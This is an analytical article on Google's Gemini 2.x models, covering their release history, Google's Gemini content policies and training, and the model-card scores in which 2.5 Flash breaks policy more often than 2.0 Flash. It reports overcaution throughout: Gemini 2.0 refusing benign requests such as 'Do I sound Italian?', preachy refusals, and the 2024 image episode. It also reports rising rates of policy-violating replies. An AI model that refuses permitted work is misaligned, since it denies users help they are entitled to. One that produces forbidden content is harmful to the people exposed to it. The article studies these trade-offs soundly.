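# Google's Gemini 2.x models: fewer refusals and the reported safety regressions

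## The Gemini 2.x models and the two kinds of refusal error

Gemini is the name of both Google's family of large language models and the chat app that runs on them. The models accept text, images, audio and video, and mostly reply in text. In 2025 Google moved from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5, which it trained to follow instructions more closely and refuse fewer requests. Google then found in its own tests that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. This could mean that Google loosened its models too far, or that it stopped them from refusing harmless questions and the additional violations are tolerable.

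### The models and their dates

Google sells each generation in several sizes. Pro is the most capable, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. A model usually appears first as an "experimental" or "preview" version, which developers can already use, and reaches general availability (GA) when Google declares it ready for production. In its changelog for the Gemini API, the interface through which outside developers call the models, Google gives these dates:

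| Model | First version in the API | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 (preview) | 23 May 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 (preview) | 23 May 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 (experimental) | 5 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 5 February 2025 (preview) | 25 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | 17 June 2025 |
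| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 April 2025 (preview) | 17 June 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17 June 2025 (preview) | 22 July 2025 |

The announcements from the time agree. *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) dates the stable Pro and Flash to 17 June 2025, and *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) dates Flash-Lite to 22 July 2025. Google Cloud, which offers the same models to businesses, lists the same general availability dates except for Gemini 1.5, which it puts one day later, on 24 May 2024.

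Gemini 2.5 Flash is the model at the centre of the dispute, and its versions are easy to confuse. Google published safety scores for the April preview and for the general availability (GA) version released in June. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) say in *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers, that the GA version is the 20 May preview without changes. Developers had therefore been using it for four weeks before the June release. 9to5Google reported that 2.5 Flash had already reached general availability in the Gemini app in May.

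Google has shut down or deprecated most of these models. It shut down Gemini 1.5 in the API on 29 September 2025 and Gemini 2.0 on 1 June 2026. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, the company deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November 2026. From 1 December it will pass requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Anyone who then repeats an old test by calling "gemini-2.5-flash" in the API will measure a different model. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that only 2.5 Flash-Lite stays in service with no end date.

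### A reputation for caution

Gemini already had a reputation for caution, due in large part to an episode in February 2024. Google stopped the Gemini app from generating images of people after it had produced pictures including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024) and had apparently refused to draw white people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed tuning that forced a range of people into pictures where it did not belong, and a model that had become "way more cautious than we intended". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offensive and biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff (Michigan Public, 2024).

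Only one of the two faults Raghavan named, excessive caution, is a refusal error. A picture of a Black Viking is an inaccurate answer, and a model could stop drawing such pictures without becoming more or less willing to answer.

The caution continued after the episode. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (April 2025), a short public document on the model's uses, limits and test results, lists "over-refusals and tone" as the model's main safety limitations. The model sometimes declined questions that broke no rule. Google's example was "Do I sound Italian?", which presumably resembles a request to guess someone's ethnicity from a voice. Refusals could also sound "preachy".

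By June, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) no longer listed over-refusal as a main limitation, only tone. Google wrote that its newer models were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". It gave no over-refusal rate in either card, so the cards provide no direct measure of the change.

### Three layers between a prompt and a reply

What a Gemini user sees depends on the model, Google's safety filters, and the product's own rules. The model writes the reply, including any written refusal. The safety filters are separate classifiers that can block a prompt or a reply regardless of what the model would do. The product's rules determine which features exist, who may use them, and what instructions the product adds to the user's prompt.

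Google can change one layer without changing the others. On 24 September 2024 it released a "civic integrity" filter for the API, which its changelog lists separately from that day's new versions of Gemini 1.5. The image episode is a clearer example. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying AI models, and the pictures came from another model, Imagen 2. Google first responded with a product rule, turning off images of people in the app and leaving work on the feature itself for later.

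Results from testing one layer therefore may not apply to another. A researcher who sends prompts to 2.5 Flash through the API, with the filters turned down as far as possible, measures something close to the bare model. Some of the violations she finds might never reach a user of the app, because a filter would catch them. A journalist who types the same prompts into the app tests all the layers together. If he gets no answer, he often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the prompt or response, or the product bars the subject. He may blame the model's training, even though retraining would not unblock a prompt that a filter stops.

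Google also uses the same model in many products. Google's Gemini Team (2025) wrote in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* that its latest models served over 1.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search, and 400 million users of the Gemini app. A single violation rate for the model can't describe what both groups see.

Google's model card for 2.5 Flash lists safety filtering as a "product-level" mitigation, separate from training steps such as supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning from feedback. The card describes its automated safety scores as results from the development phase. This suggests that the scores measure the trained model itself, but Google does not state whether any filter was on.

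### Two errors of one decision

Whichever layer decides, the choice is to answer the prompt or decline it. Google's content policy determines which is correct, so the two possible errors are answering a prompt that should be declined and declining one that should be answered.

An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the developer's own policy allows. Google similarly describes it in the 2.0 Flash card as the model refusing when an answer "would not violate policies".

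A policy violation is an output that breaks Google's content rules. Google's list of content it tries to prevent in 2.5 Flash includes child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. A violation need not hurt anyone, since an explicit scene that an adult novelist asked for counts as one just as instructions for hurting people do.

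Reducing one error tends to increase the other because a prompt's wording often doesn't reveal its purpose. A novelist may want a hateful speech for a villain in the 1930s. Someone else may want the same speech to post online, and may well claim to be a novelist. A model that helps everyone who mentions fiction will write propaganda for some of them, but refusing them all would also deny help to the novelists.

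It helps to think of the model as scoring how suspicious each prompt is and refusing those above a threshold. A language model may not contain any such score, but training can shift its behaviour as if it did. A developer who wants fewer over-refusals can therefore do two different things. It can raise the threshold, so that the model answers more doubtful prompts, or it can improve the model's discrimination, meaning its ability to tell allowed prompts from forbidden ones.

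### An invented example

A hypothetical test has 900 allowed prompts and 100 forbidden ones. All the figures in this example are invented and do not describe any Gemini model. Model A refuses 20% of the allowed prompts and answers 10% of the forbidden ones. Its developer then tries each remedy separately. The looser version has a lower threshold for answering but is no better at telling allowed prompts from forbidden ones, while the sharper version is better at telling them apart.

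| | Model A | Looser version | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusals among 900 allowed prompts | 180 (20%) | 72 (8%) | 72 (8%) |
| Violations among 100 forbidden prompts | 10 (10%) | 25 (25%) | 7 (7%) |
| Refusals of any kind, out of 1,000 | 270 | 147 | 165 |
| Errors of either kind, out of 1,000 | 190 | 97 | 79 |

A user who asks only ordinary questions could not tell the two new versions apart, because both eliminate 108 needless refusals. They differ only on the forbidden prompts, of which the looser version answers 25 and the sharper one answers 7.

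A little statistics makes the distinction exact. Assume that the suspicion scores of allowed prompts form a bell curve, that those of forbidden prompts form another of the same width, and that the model refuses everything above its threshold. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is then

d = z(1 − over-refusal rate) + z(1 − violation rate)

where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For Model A that gives 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. The looser version also comes out at about 2.1: it has moved its threshold and learned practically nothing. The sharper version comes out at about 2.9.

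The looser version makes far fewer errors than Model A, 97 against 190, but that count treats an over-refusal and a violation as equally bad. The looser version has 108 fewer over-refusals and 15 more violations, or about seven fewer over-refusals for each extra violation. Anyone who thinks an average violation is worse than about seven over-refusals should therefore prefer Model A. The sharper version makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better than Model A however the two are weighted, which is why every developer would like to claim that pattern.

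The trade-off also depends on what share of prompts is forbidden. If only 10 prompts in 1,000 were forbidden, the same looser version would make about 119 fewer over-refusals and 1.5 more violations, a ratio of roughly 79 to one. People who agree about how bad each error is can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model if some judge it on a test set full of forbidden prompts and others on an app's everyday traffic.

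Filters change the totals again. If a filter catches 60% of the forbidden answers, users would see 4 violations from Model A and 10 from the looser version. Both totals fall, but the looser version's is still two and a half times as high. The filter will also block some proper answers. If it blocks 3% of the 828 that the looser version gives to allowed prompts, users would see about 25 refusals in addition to the model's own.

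### What each pattern looks like in published scores

When both error rates are reported, it is easy to tell a lower threshold from better discrimination. A lower threshold reduces over-refusals but increases violations. In the example, over-refusals fall 12 percentage points and violations rise 15. With better discrimination, over-refusals fall while violations hold steady or also fall, as in the example where over-refusals drop 12 points and violations drop 3.

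Either rate alone supports much weaker conclusions than the two together. The over-refusal rate is identical for the looser and the sharper version, so it can't distinguish them. A model could get a perfect violation rate of zero by refusing every prompt. An overall refusal rate is not much better, because it falls in both cases and doesn't show which refusals have gone.

The size of a reported change also depends on the denominator. In the looser version, violations rise from 10% to 25% of the forbidden prompts, an increase of 15 percentage points, or 150% in relative terms. As a share of all 1,000 prompts, the same violations rise from 1% to 2.5%, an increase of 1.5 points. A published change is hard to judge unless the developer also gives the starting rate and the mix of prompts.

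A developer can also apply both remedies at once, and this is probably the most common case in practice, since a new generation of models changes in many ways together. If the developer lowers the threshold of the sharper version, with its distance of 2.9, until it refuses only 2% of the allowed prompts, it will answer about 20% of the forbidden ones. That is twice Model A's violation rate, even though the sharper version is better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, because the developer used the improvement to answer more prompts. A rise in violations therefore does not show that a model's judgment got worse.

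Real replies also don't always fit the table. A model can answer part of a request, give harmless advice in response to a dangerous question, or include a violation in its reply to an innocent prompt. Scoring each reply as one of two categories loses some of this detail, and a judge has to decide which category applies.

The Gemini Team described the 2.5 models in terms close to the sharper pattern, as "substantially better at providing safe responses without interfering with important use cases". The model card for 2.5 Flash reports that violations rose by 8.7 points on text prompts and 12.9 on prompts with images. Taken at face value, those scores do not fit that pattern. They fit a lower threshold equally well with or without better discrimination. Over-refusal rates for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, alongside the violation rates, would help considerably in distinguishing between those two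 explanations.

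## What Google's guidelines and training asked of Gemini

What Google allows determines which refusals count as over-refusals and which answers count as violations. Google published its rules for the Gemini app on 25 July 2024, more than four months before the first version of Gemini 2.0 and eight months before the first version of Gemini 2.5. Because the rules came first, readers can check whether Google rewrote them for Gemini 2.5 or changed only the training.

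### The two documents of July 2024

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists outputs that the app should avoid. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes more broadly how the app should treat its users, and gives example prompts with the kind of reply Google wants for each. Subramanya (2024) announced both in *Gemini’s big upgrade*, a post mostly about a faster model for the free version of the app. The documents' stated purpose was to help people understand how Google handles "complex and sensitive topics", including political, religious and moral ones.

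The image episode in February 2024 made Gemini look both overcautious and politically slanted. Then, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024), Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, in response to queries that Google called very rare or malicious. The criticism of both episodes gave Google reason to promise fewer refusals as well as fewer bad answers, and it made both promises.

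### Six kinds of output to avoid

In its guidelines, Google first states its goal for Gemini to help people as much as it can without offending anyone or causing real-world harm. Google then lists six kinds of output to avoid.

- **Threats to child safety:** child sexual abuse material and anything else that exploits or sexualises children.
- **Dangerous activities:** instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and practical help with things like buying illegal drugs or building weapons.
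- **Violence and gore:** sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional".
- **Harmful factual inaccuracies:** false statements that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances, such as a false disaster alert or medical information that conflicts with the scientific consensus.
- **Harassment, incitement and discrimination:** calls to attack people, bullying, and statements that dehumanise a legally protected group or advocate discrimination against it.
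- **Sexually explicit material:** pornography, erotic content, and depictions of rape or sexual abuse.

All six describe outputs, and Google does not name any subject that Gemini must avoid altogether or any kind of person it must not help. A question about heroin breaks no rule, and neither does an answer that explains how the drug affects the body but not how to buy it. A model that refuses because of the topic alone is therefore over-refusing by Google's standard.

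Google qualifies the list by saying that "context matters" and that it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses, but it does not say how much these count. If a novelist asks for a speech by a Nazi official, the speech will dehumanise a protected group, which the list forbids, but its artistic use might excuse it. Two careful graders could disagree about that speech without either misreading the guidelines. This matters for the later dispute because Google traced most of the replies that its tests marked down in Gemini 2.5 to explicit requests for sexual or hateful content, largely in creative work.

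Google also concedes that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", especially when a prompt is challenging. In *An overview of the Gemini app*, a companion document of the same date, Manyika and Hsiao call it a "false positive" when Gemini declines a reasonable prompt and a "false negative" when it gives an inappropriate answer. They add that false positives can look like political bias, for example if the app answers a question about one side of an issue but declines the same question about the other.

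The guidelines also apply after training, when the app answers a prompt. Manyika and Hsiao explain that the app drafts several replies, checks each against the guidelines, ranks those that pass, and shows the best.

### Directions first, limits third

Google's "Our approach" has three headings: follow your directions, adapt to your needs, and safeguard your experience. Google calls Gemini a "steerable tool" that should follow the user's instructions within specific limits and should not convey an opinion unless the user tells it to. Google acknowledges that users may therefore create things with Gemini that other people find offensive, and says that such replies do not necessarily reflect Google's own beliefs.

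This is in some tension with the guidelines, whose opening goal includes avoiding offence. The conflict is mostly resolved because offence alone is not one of the six categories. A crude joke about a religion may offend many people, but it breaks none of the specific rules unless it dehumanises believers or encourages discrimination or violence against them. In practice the six categories determine what is allowed, which includes a good deal of offensive material.

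Under the third heading, Google describes the guidelines that limit Gemini's answers as "narrow". Its examples of what they cover are pornography, excessively gory images and instructions for self-harm. Google says that the guidelines rarely prevent Gemini from answering, and that when they do, it tries to be clear about why. In future, it aims "to reduce instances where Gemini does not respond to your prompt" and wants Gemini to learn to answer more questions, however unusual. It also warns that odd prompts may produce odd, inaccurate or offensive replies.

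Google's aim of reducing non-responses is broader than fixing over-refusals, because non-responses include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Google could reduce them by improving the model's judgment, giving partial answers where it used to give none, or allowing more. It does not say which it means. It also sets no matching target for violations, although the six limits remain in force.

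### What the example prompts show

Google's example prompts are more informative than its principles, because they show what it wants when following directions conflicts with something else.

If a user asks for a letter about how lowering taxes can better support communities, Google asks only that Gemini fulfil the request. Gemini need not add the case for higher taxes, because Google wants several points of view on divisive topics only when the user has not asked for a particular one. A model that declined to write the letter, or added a paragraph about underfunded schools, would fall short of this standard without breaking any of the six rules. Google also wants Gemini to summarise an uploaded article about climate change without adding new information or value judgments.

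If the user has not chosen a side and asks, for example, whether North Dakota or South Dakota is the better state, Google wants Gemini to say that people disagree, offer a range of relevant information, and perhaps ask a follow-up question. Google does not consider the lack of a correct answer a reason to decline.

In the harder moon landing example, a user asks for arguments that the landing was fake. Gemini should warmly explain why the claim is untrue and give the facts, but also note that some people believe it and provide some of their popular arguments. Google wants the correction even though none of the six categories requires it, since a false belief about the moon landing is unlikely to harm anyone's health, safety or finances. The user gets a rebuttal she did not ask for, so following directions is not quite an absolute priority even where no rule is at stake. It is unclear whether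 a grader who scored only instruction following would give that reply full marks.

The Tide Pod challenge, a viral dare to swallow a laundry pod, falls within the dangerous activities category. Google wants Gemini to explain in general terms what the challenge is, leave out detailed instructions, and describe the risks. This reply is a refusal because it declines part of the request, and it is correct under Google's rules, but it withholds only the instructions. A parent who heard the phrase at school and wanted to know what it meant would get a complete answer.

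Axios reported that in 2024, if someone asked whom to vote for in the next US presidential election, Gemini was also meant to give no answer and refer the person to Google Search. This followed a wider restriction on election questions, which Google had introduced "out of an abundance of caution", according to TechRadar's *Google restricts Gemini AI in answering election-based questions*. None of the six categories covers voting advice, so Google had at least one refusal rule outside the guidelines it called narrow. A tester who knew only the six categories would have wrongly counted that refusal as an over-refusal.

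### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The policy guidelines have barely changed. The September 2024 version has the same six categories, examples and remark about context as the May and August 2026 versions, which are identical to each other. The 2026 versions use British spelling, presumably because they come from a regional edition of the site, and have a few minor wording changes. None of these edits permits anything that the 2024 version forbade.

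The evidence for the 2024 wording of "Our approach" comes mainly from press coverage. Tom's Guide's *Gemini gets new rules of behavior* describes the moon landing example, the aim of answering unusual questions, and Google's plan to explore filters that users could adjust. All three are still on the page in 2026. Google also still says on the page that Gems, customised versions of Gemini, will arrive "soon", just as Manyika and Hsiao did in July 2024, so it has probably left most of the page unchanged. The coverage does not quote the sentence about reducing non-responses, so dating that sentence to 2024 is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

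The only known substantive change is that Google removed the voting example. Google now tells voters that the Gemini app gives voting requirements, key dates and real-time results directly in its replies. That is looser than sending people to Search, but it concerns facts about elections and does not show that Gemini will recommend a candidate. Google may have removed the example because the 2024 election was over, and no evidence connects the removal to Gemini 2.5.

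"Our approach" also refers to Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, a separate set of rules for what users may do. Google last modified the policy on 17 December 2024, three months before the first version of Gemini 2.5.

Google did not loosen its published rules to suit the new models. The reduction in refusals fits an aim that Google had almost certainly put in writing by the summer of 2024. However, there are two reasons to treat this conclusion with caution.

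Google trains Gemini for more than its published rules cover. Google's *An update on our mental health work*, for example, says that the company trained Gemini not to reinforce users' false beliefs, and that protections for minors are designed to prevent it from acting like a companion. Neither is in the policy guidelines. If Google can add trained behaviours without changing the public text, it can presumably also train less strictly for an existing rule without changing that text.

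Google already had this aim in July 2024, before it released the first version of Gemini 2.0 in December, yet it says the 2.0 models refused too much. The aim can explain why Google thought the correction was justified, but not why the correction came in 2025 or how far it went.

Google told users to expect fewer refusals and some offensive replies, but it never said that it would accept more outputs in the six forbidden categories. If Gemini 2.5 produces more of those outputs, it is breaking the 2024 rules more often, even if it also serves Google's written 2024 aim better.

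### The app's list and the models' list

Google judges the models against a slightly different list, though both lists have six entries and are easy to confuse. The Gemini Team names its six safety policies in the technical report on Gemini 2.5, and they match those in the model card for 2.5 Flash.

| Policy guidelines for the app | Policies for the models |
|---|---|
| Threats to child safety | Child sexual abuse and exploitation |
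| Dangerous activities | Dangerous content |
| Violence and gore | No separate entry |
| Harmful factual inaccuracies | Medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus |
| Harassment, incitement and discrimination | Hate speech; harassment (two entries) |
| Sexually explicit material | Sexually explicit content |

The technical report's list for the models has no entry for gore, and the only harmful inaccuracies it covers are in medical advice. If graders apply it as written, a gratuitously bloody story or a false report of an earthquake would break the app's guidelines without raising the violation rate in a model card. The list also has no equivalent of the app guidelines' remark about context. Google may well give its graders guidance about context, but readers of a published violation rate can't tell how graders treated the novelist's Nazi speech.

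The two lists agree closely on the most serious content, and Google applies the policies to every form of input. For example, instructions for suicide violate them whether the user typed the question or uploaded a picture of it.

### Two rules about what the model should do

The Gemini Team sets a second standard next to the policies, under the name "desiderata", meaning things wanted. It has two parts.

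1. **Help the user.** The model should fulfil the request, and should refuse only if it can't find a response that meets the user's goals without violating policy.
2. **Assume good intent.** If a refusal is necessary, the model should word it respectfully and make no assumptions about the user's intent.

Under the rule on helping the user, the model should look for a reply that would meet the user's goals within the policies, and give it if one exists. If none exists, the model may refuse. A prompt that merely sounds dangerous does not justify a refusal if there is a permissible answer. Because the rule refers to the user's goals as well as the request, the model also has to infer what the person wants. Someone who asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge may only want to know what it is, and the model can explain that harmlessly.

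Google defines the other rule, "Assume good intent", as a rule against preaching, which applies only once the model has decided to refuse. Despite its name, it doesn't cover whether the model should give people the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether to answer. In the introduction to the technical report, the Gemini Team similarly says that the 2.5 models are better at avoiding "lecturing end users".

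Google therefore gives no explicit rule for how far to believe a user who claims a good purpose. The omission makes some sense if the policies apply only to outputs, because working bomb instructions are equally usable whoever asked for them. It makes less sense for fiction, because whether a hateful speech is acceptable depends on its use, and the user's word is usually the only evidence of that.

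### From rules to training

Google first turns its policies and desiderata into metrics. For the policies, it measures how often the model's outputs violate them. For the desiderata, it measures helpfulness, meaning how well the model fulfils requests that it should fulfil, and how objective and respectful the model's tone is. Google automates most of these tests, so developers can run them on each new version of the model. An over-refusal lowers the helpfulness metric, but Google does not describe a separate metric for refusals.

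Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Google filters these documents according to its strictest policies. Since Gemini 2.0, Google has also tested how easily it can steer a model towards different viewpoints and values, which fits the idea of a steerable tool. The Gemini Team describes nothing that discourages refusals until the two stages that follow.

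In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers. Google collects difficult prompts, some produced by other models and tools that probe for weaknesses and some from people's conversations with the model. It looks for replies that violate a policy and for refusals "when a helpful, non-policy-violating answer exists". Google then produces better answers through human revision and automated methods loosely based on Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI is an Anthropic technique in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.

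Google's example of an over-refusal by Gemini 2.0 Flash, in response to the question "Do I sound Italian?", shows how this would work, although Google does not say that it trained on that prompt. A reviewer would mark the refusal as a failure because a harmless answer exists. Google would then write or generate such an answer and add the question and answer to the training examples. After enough similar pairs, the model should answer related questions that were never in the examples. This generalisation is the goal, but it is also a risk, because a model that learns to answer such questions might also start guessing a stranger's ethnicity from a recording.

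In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Google calls its version reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback because the score combines those two sources.

The human part is a preference model, which Google calls the Data Reward Model. People compare several candidate replies to the same prompt and say which are better. Google trains the model to predict those judgments, so it can score millions of new replies without asking people to rate them. The critic is a language model that grades replies against a written rubric. It needs no new human ratings, and Google can revise the rubric without retraining anything. In principle, Google could penalize needless refusals more heavily by editing a few sentences of the rubric.

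Google also runs safety and other tests continuously during this stage. Presumably its developers could see violations and helpfulness changing as they trained Gemini 2.5, and knew about the trade-off before the model was finished.

### Where a refusal is penalised

The Gemini Team explicitly mentions correcting needless refusals only when it describes supervised fine-tuning. It describes reinforcement learning more generally, as steering the model away from policy violations and training it to be helpful. A needless refusal probably lowers both parts of the reinforcement learning score, since people tend to prefer an answer to a refusal when the question is harmless, and the refusal would score worse on a rubric based on the desiderata. But Google doesn't publish the rubric or the weight of each part.

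Those weights matter because a score works differently from the written rule. Under the desiderata, policy comes first and the model helps as much as it can within it. A combined score can instead let a gain in helpfulness offset the risk of a violation. Suppose that a model thinks there is a probability p that answering a prompt would be a violation. If answering would be fine, a refusal costs it h points. If answering would be a violation, the answer costs it v points. It then scores better on average by answering whenever

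p < h / (h + v)

With invented penalties of 1 for a needless refusal (h) and 9 for a violation (v), the model should answer when the risk of a violation is below 10%. If the developer triples h to 3 and leaves v unchanged, the model's threshold in the two-error model rises to 25%. The model then answers riskier prompts, even though the developer has not changed any safety rule.

This calculation simplifies real training. The model does not compute p, and the same training can teach it to recognise forbidden prompts better, which would offset the effect. Still, the calculation shows how Google could unintentionally increase violations by rewarding helpfulness more, even without changing its published policies.

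Google also put more computing power into reinforcement learning after Gemini 1.5. The Gemini Team presents this mainly as a way to improve the models' abilities, but it can also strengthen whatever behavior the training rewards.

### Google's reason for the change

The Gemini Team says that the 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests". For Gemini 2.5, it therefore focused on helpfulness and instruction following to reduce those refusals, while "prioritizing safety". It adds that the newer models' greater willingness to answer can affect the automated safety scores.

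Some evidence supports the first part of this account. Google listed over-refusal as a limitation in the model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash before it published the technical report, so it did not invent the problem afterwards to excuse a bad result. Scores for instruction following also fell from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0 and rose again with 2.5. However, these scores come from Google too, and a model can follow instructions badly without refusing anything.

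Google's account is weaker on what counts as benign. If Gemini 2.5's extra answers were all replies to harmless questions, they should not have raised the violation rate, except where the automated graders made mistakes. Google says that greater willingness to answer can affect the safety scores, which implies that its own graders mark some of the new replies as violations. Either those graders are too strict about borderline material, or Gemini 2.5 should still have refused some of the requests it now answers, at least in part.

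## The automated safety scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash on five automated scores. The June 2025 version of its model card covers both the April preview and the general availability (GA) version. Each figure is the new model's score minus the score of 2.0 Flash, in percentage points. Google reported these differences:

| Score | What it measures | Preview | GA | Better when |
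|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Policy violations in replies to text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 | Lower |
| Multilingual safety | Policy violations across several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | Lower |
| Image-to-text safety | Policy violations in replies to prompts with images | +9.6 | +12.9 | Lower |
| Tone | How objective the model's refusals sound | +10.1 | +12.7 | Higher |
| Instruction following | Doing what the user asks while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 | Higher |

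A plus sign in the three safety rows means that the new model broke Google's rules more often, while in the rows for tone and instruction following it means that the model did better. Google marks improvements in green and regressions, including higher violation scores, in red. The GA version did worse than 2.0 Flash on all three safety measures. The preview did worse on text and images but slightly better across languages.

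On text prompts, the gap to 2.0 Flash roughly doubled between the two versions. In the technical report, the Gemini Team still described the 2.5 family as maintaining "robust" safety metrics compared with the 2.0 and 1.5 models. That description is hard to reconcile with the Flash scores, unless "robust" allows for a noticeable decline.

### How Google scores the models

Google states that these scores come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, calls Google's grader an "autorater". An autorater is typically a language model with written grading instructions, though Google doesn't describe this one.

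Google presumably has each model answer sets of test prompts and has the autorater judge each reply against the safety policies. It publishes the difference between the two models' violation rates, but the card doesn't include either rate, the number of prompts, or how the prompts divide among the six policies.

Without the number of prompts, it is hard to tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. If the text test had 1,000 prompts and both models had a true violation rate of 10%, chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about 2.6 points in 19 runs out of 20. By that standard, the multilingual change of 1.55 points could be noise, but the changes of 8.7 and 12.9 points are too large to be. Using the same prompts for both models would probably reduce the noise, and using fewer prompts would increase it.

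The tone score has a different problem: it measures the tone of refusals, and the two models refuse different things. If 2.5 Flash answers the harmless questions that 2.0 Flash refused with its most irritating lectures, its average tone would improve even if it worded its other refusals exactly as 2.0 Flash did. Some of the 12.7-point improvement may therefore come from dropping those refusals.

### What the missing base rates hide

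An increase of 8.7 points can be a large or a modest change, depending on how often 2.0 Flash broke the rules. The starting rates in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed rate for 2.0 Flash | Resulting rate for 2.5 Flash GA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% | 9.7 times |
| 5% | 13.7% | 2.7 times |
| 15% | 23.7% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 38.7% | 1.3 times |

The published difference is consistent with either a low or a high violation rate for the old model. If the old rate was 5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash breaks the rules almost three times as often, but if it was 30%, both models do badly on this test and the new one is somewhat worse.

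The reported score differences put some limits on the actual scores. A violation rate can't be negative, so 2.5 Flash GA must have broken the rules on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts. An instruction-following score presumably can't exceed 100%, so 2.0 Flash scored at most 66.5%.

Other model cards suggest that 2.0 Flash's violation rate on text was not close to zero. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares 2.5 Pro with Deep Think, a variant that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. Deep Think's violation rate on text was 16.3 percentage points lower, so 2.5 Pro broke the rules on at least 16.3% of the prompts in that version of the test. By the same reasoning, the May card for 2.5 Pro implies a rate of at least 8.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither model is 2.0 Flash, and Google changes the tests between cards, but given these rates, 2.0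 Flash's rate probably wasn't as low as 1%. A tenfold increase is therefore unlikely, though a doubling is quite possible.

These rates come from test prompts, many of which presumably invite a violation, so a 16% rate does not mean one in six conversations with Gemini contains forbidden material.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card, which its *Model cards* index dates to May 2026, again reports safety scores only as differences from the previous model.

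### Points read as percentages

Google calls its figures an "absolute percentage increase or decrease". "Absolute" here means that they are percentage points, but readers can easily miss the word next to a plain percent sign.

The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on this case, *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), opens with an AI-generated summary. According to that summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash produces "4.1% more unsafe text" than 2.0 Flash and 9.6% more unsafe image captions.

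Most readers would take "4.1% more" as a relative increase and so underestimate the regression, because Google reported an increase of 4.1 percentage points. If the old rate was 5%, a relative increase of 4.1% would raise it to only 5.2%, while an increase of 4.1 points would raise it to 9.1%, which is 82% more. If the old rate was 30%, the new rate would be 31.2% under the relative reading and 34.1% under the correct one.

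"Image captions" is also too narrow a term for the image-to-text test, which covers written replies to prompts that contain images. A reply could be a story about the people in a photograph.

The OECD classified the case as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage reported a possible risk but no actual harm. Google's scores also show only a possible risk, since the model's responses to test prompts don't reach anyone outside the company.

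### Did the text regression really double?

The published gap on text between 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash doubled from the preview to the GA version, but the violation rate itself did not double unless 2.0 Flash's rate was at or near zero. If 2.0 Flash's rate were 5%, the preview's would be 9.1% and the GA version's 13.7%, about one and a half times as high.

A change in the test might also account for some of the difference. Google writes in the June Flash card that its results come from improved evaluations and are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The two columns within the card should therefore be comparable. But the preview's figures in that card, 4.1 and 9.6, match those in the OECD entry, which draws on articles from 3 May. Either Google's changes to the test did not affect the preview's scores, or Google made the changes before May, or it copied the old figures into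 the new table.

The cards for 2.5 Pro show how much a revised test can matter. Google scored the March version of 2.5 Pro twice against the same older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. Google published the original results on 16 April, and on 9 May Google replaced them with results from "new and improved evaluations" and added a newer preview:

| Difference from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | March model, April card | March model, May card | May preview, May card |
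|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
| Multilingual safety | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
| Image-to-text safety | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Instruction following | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

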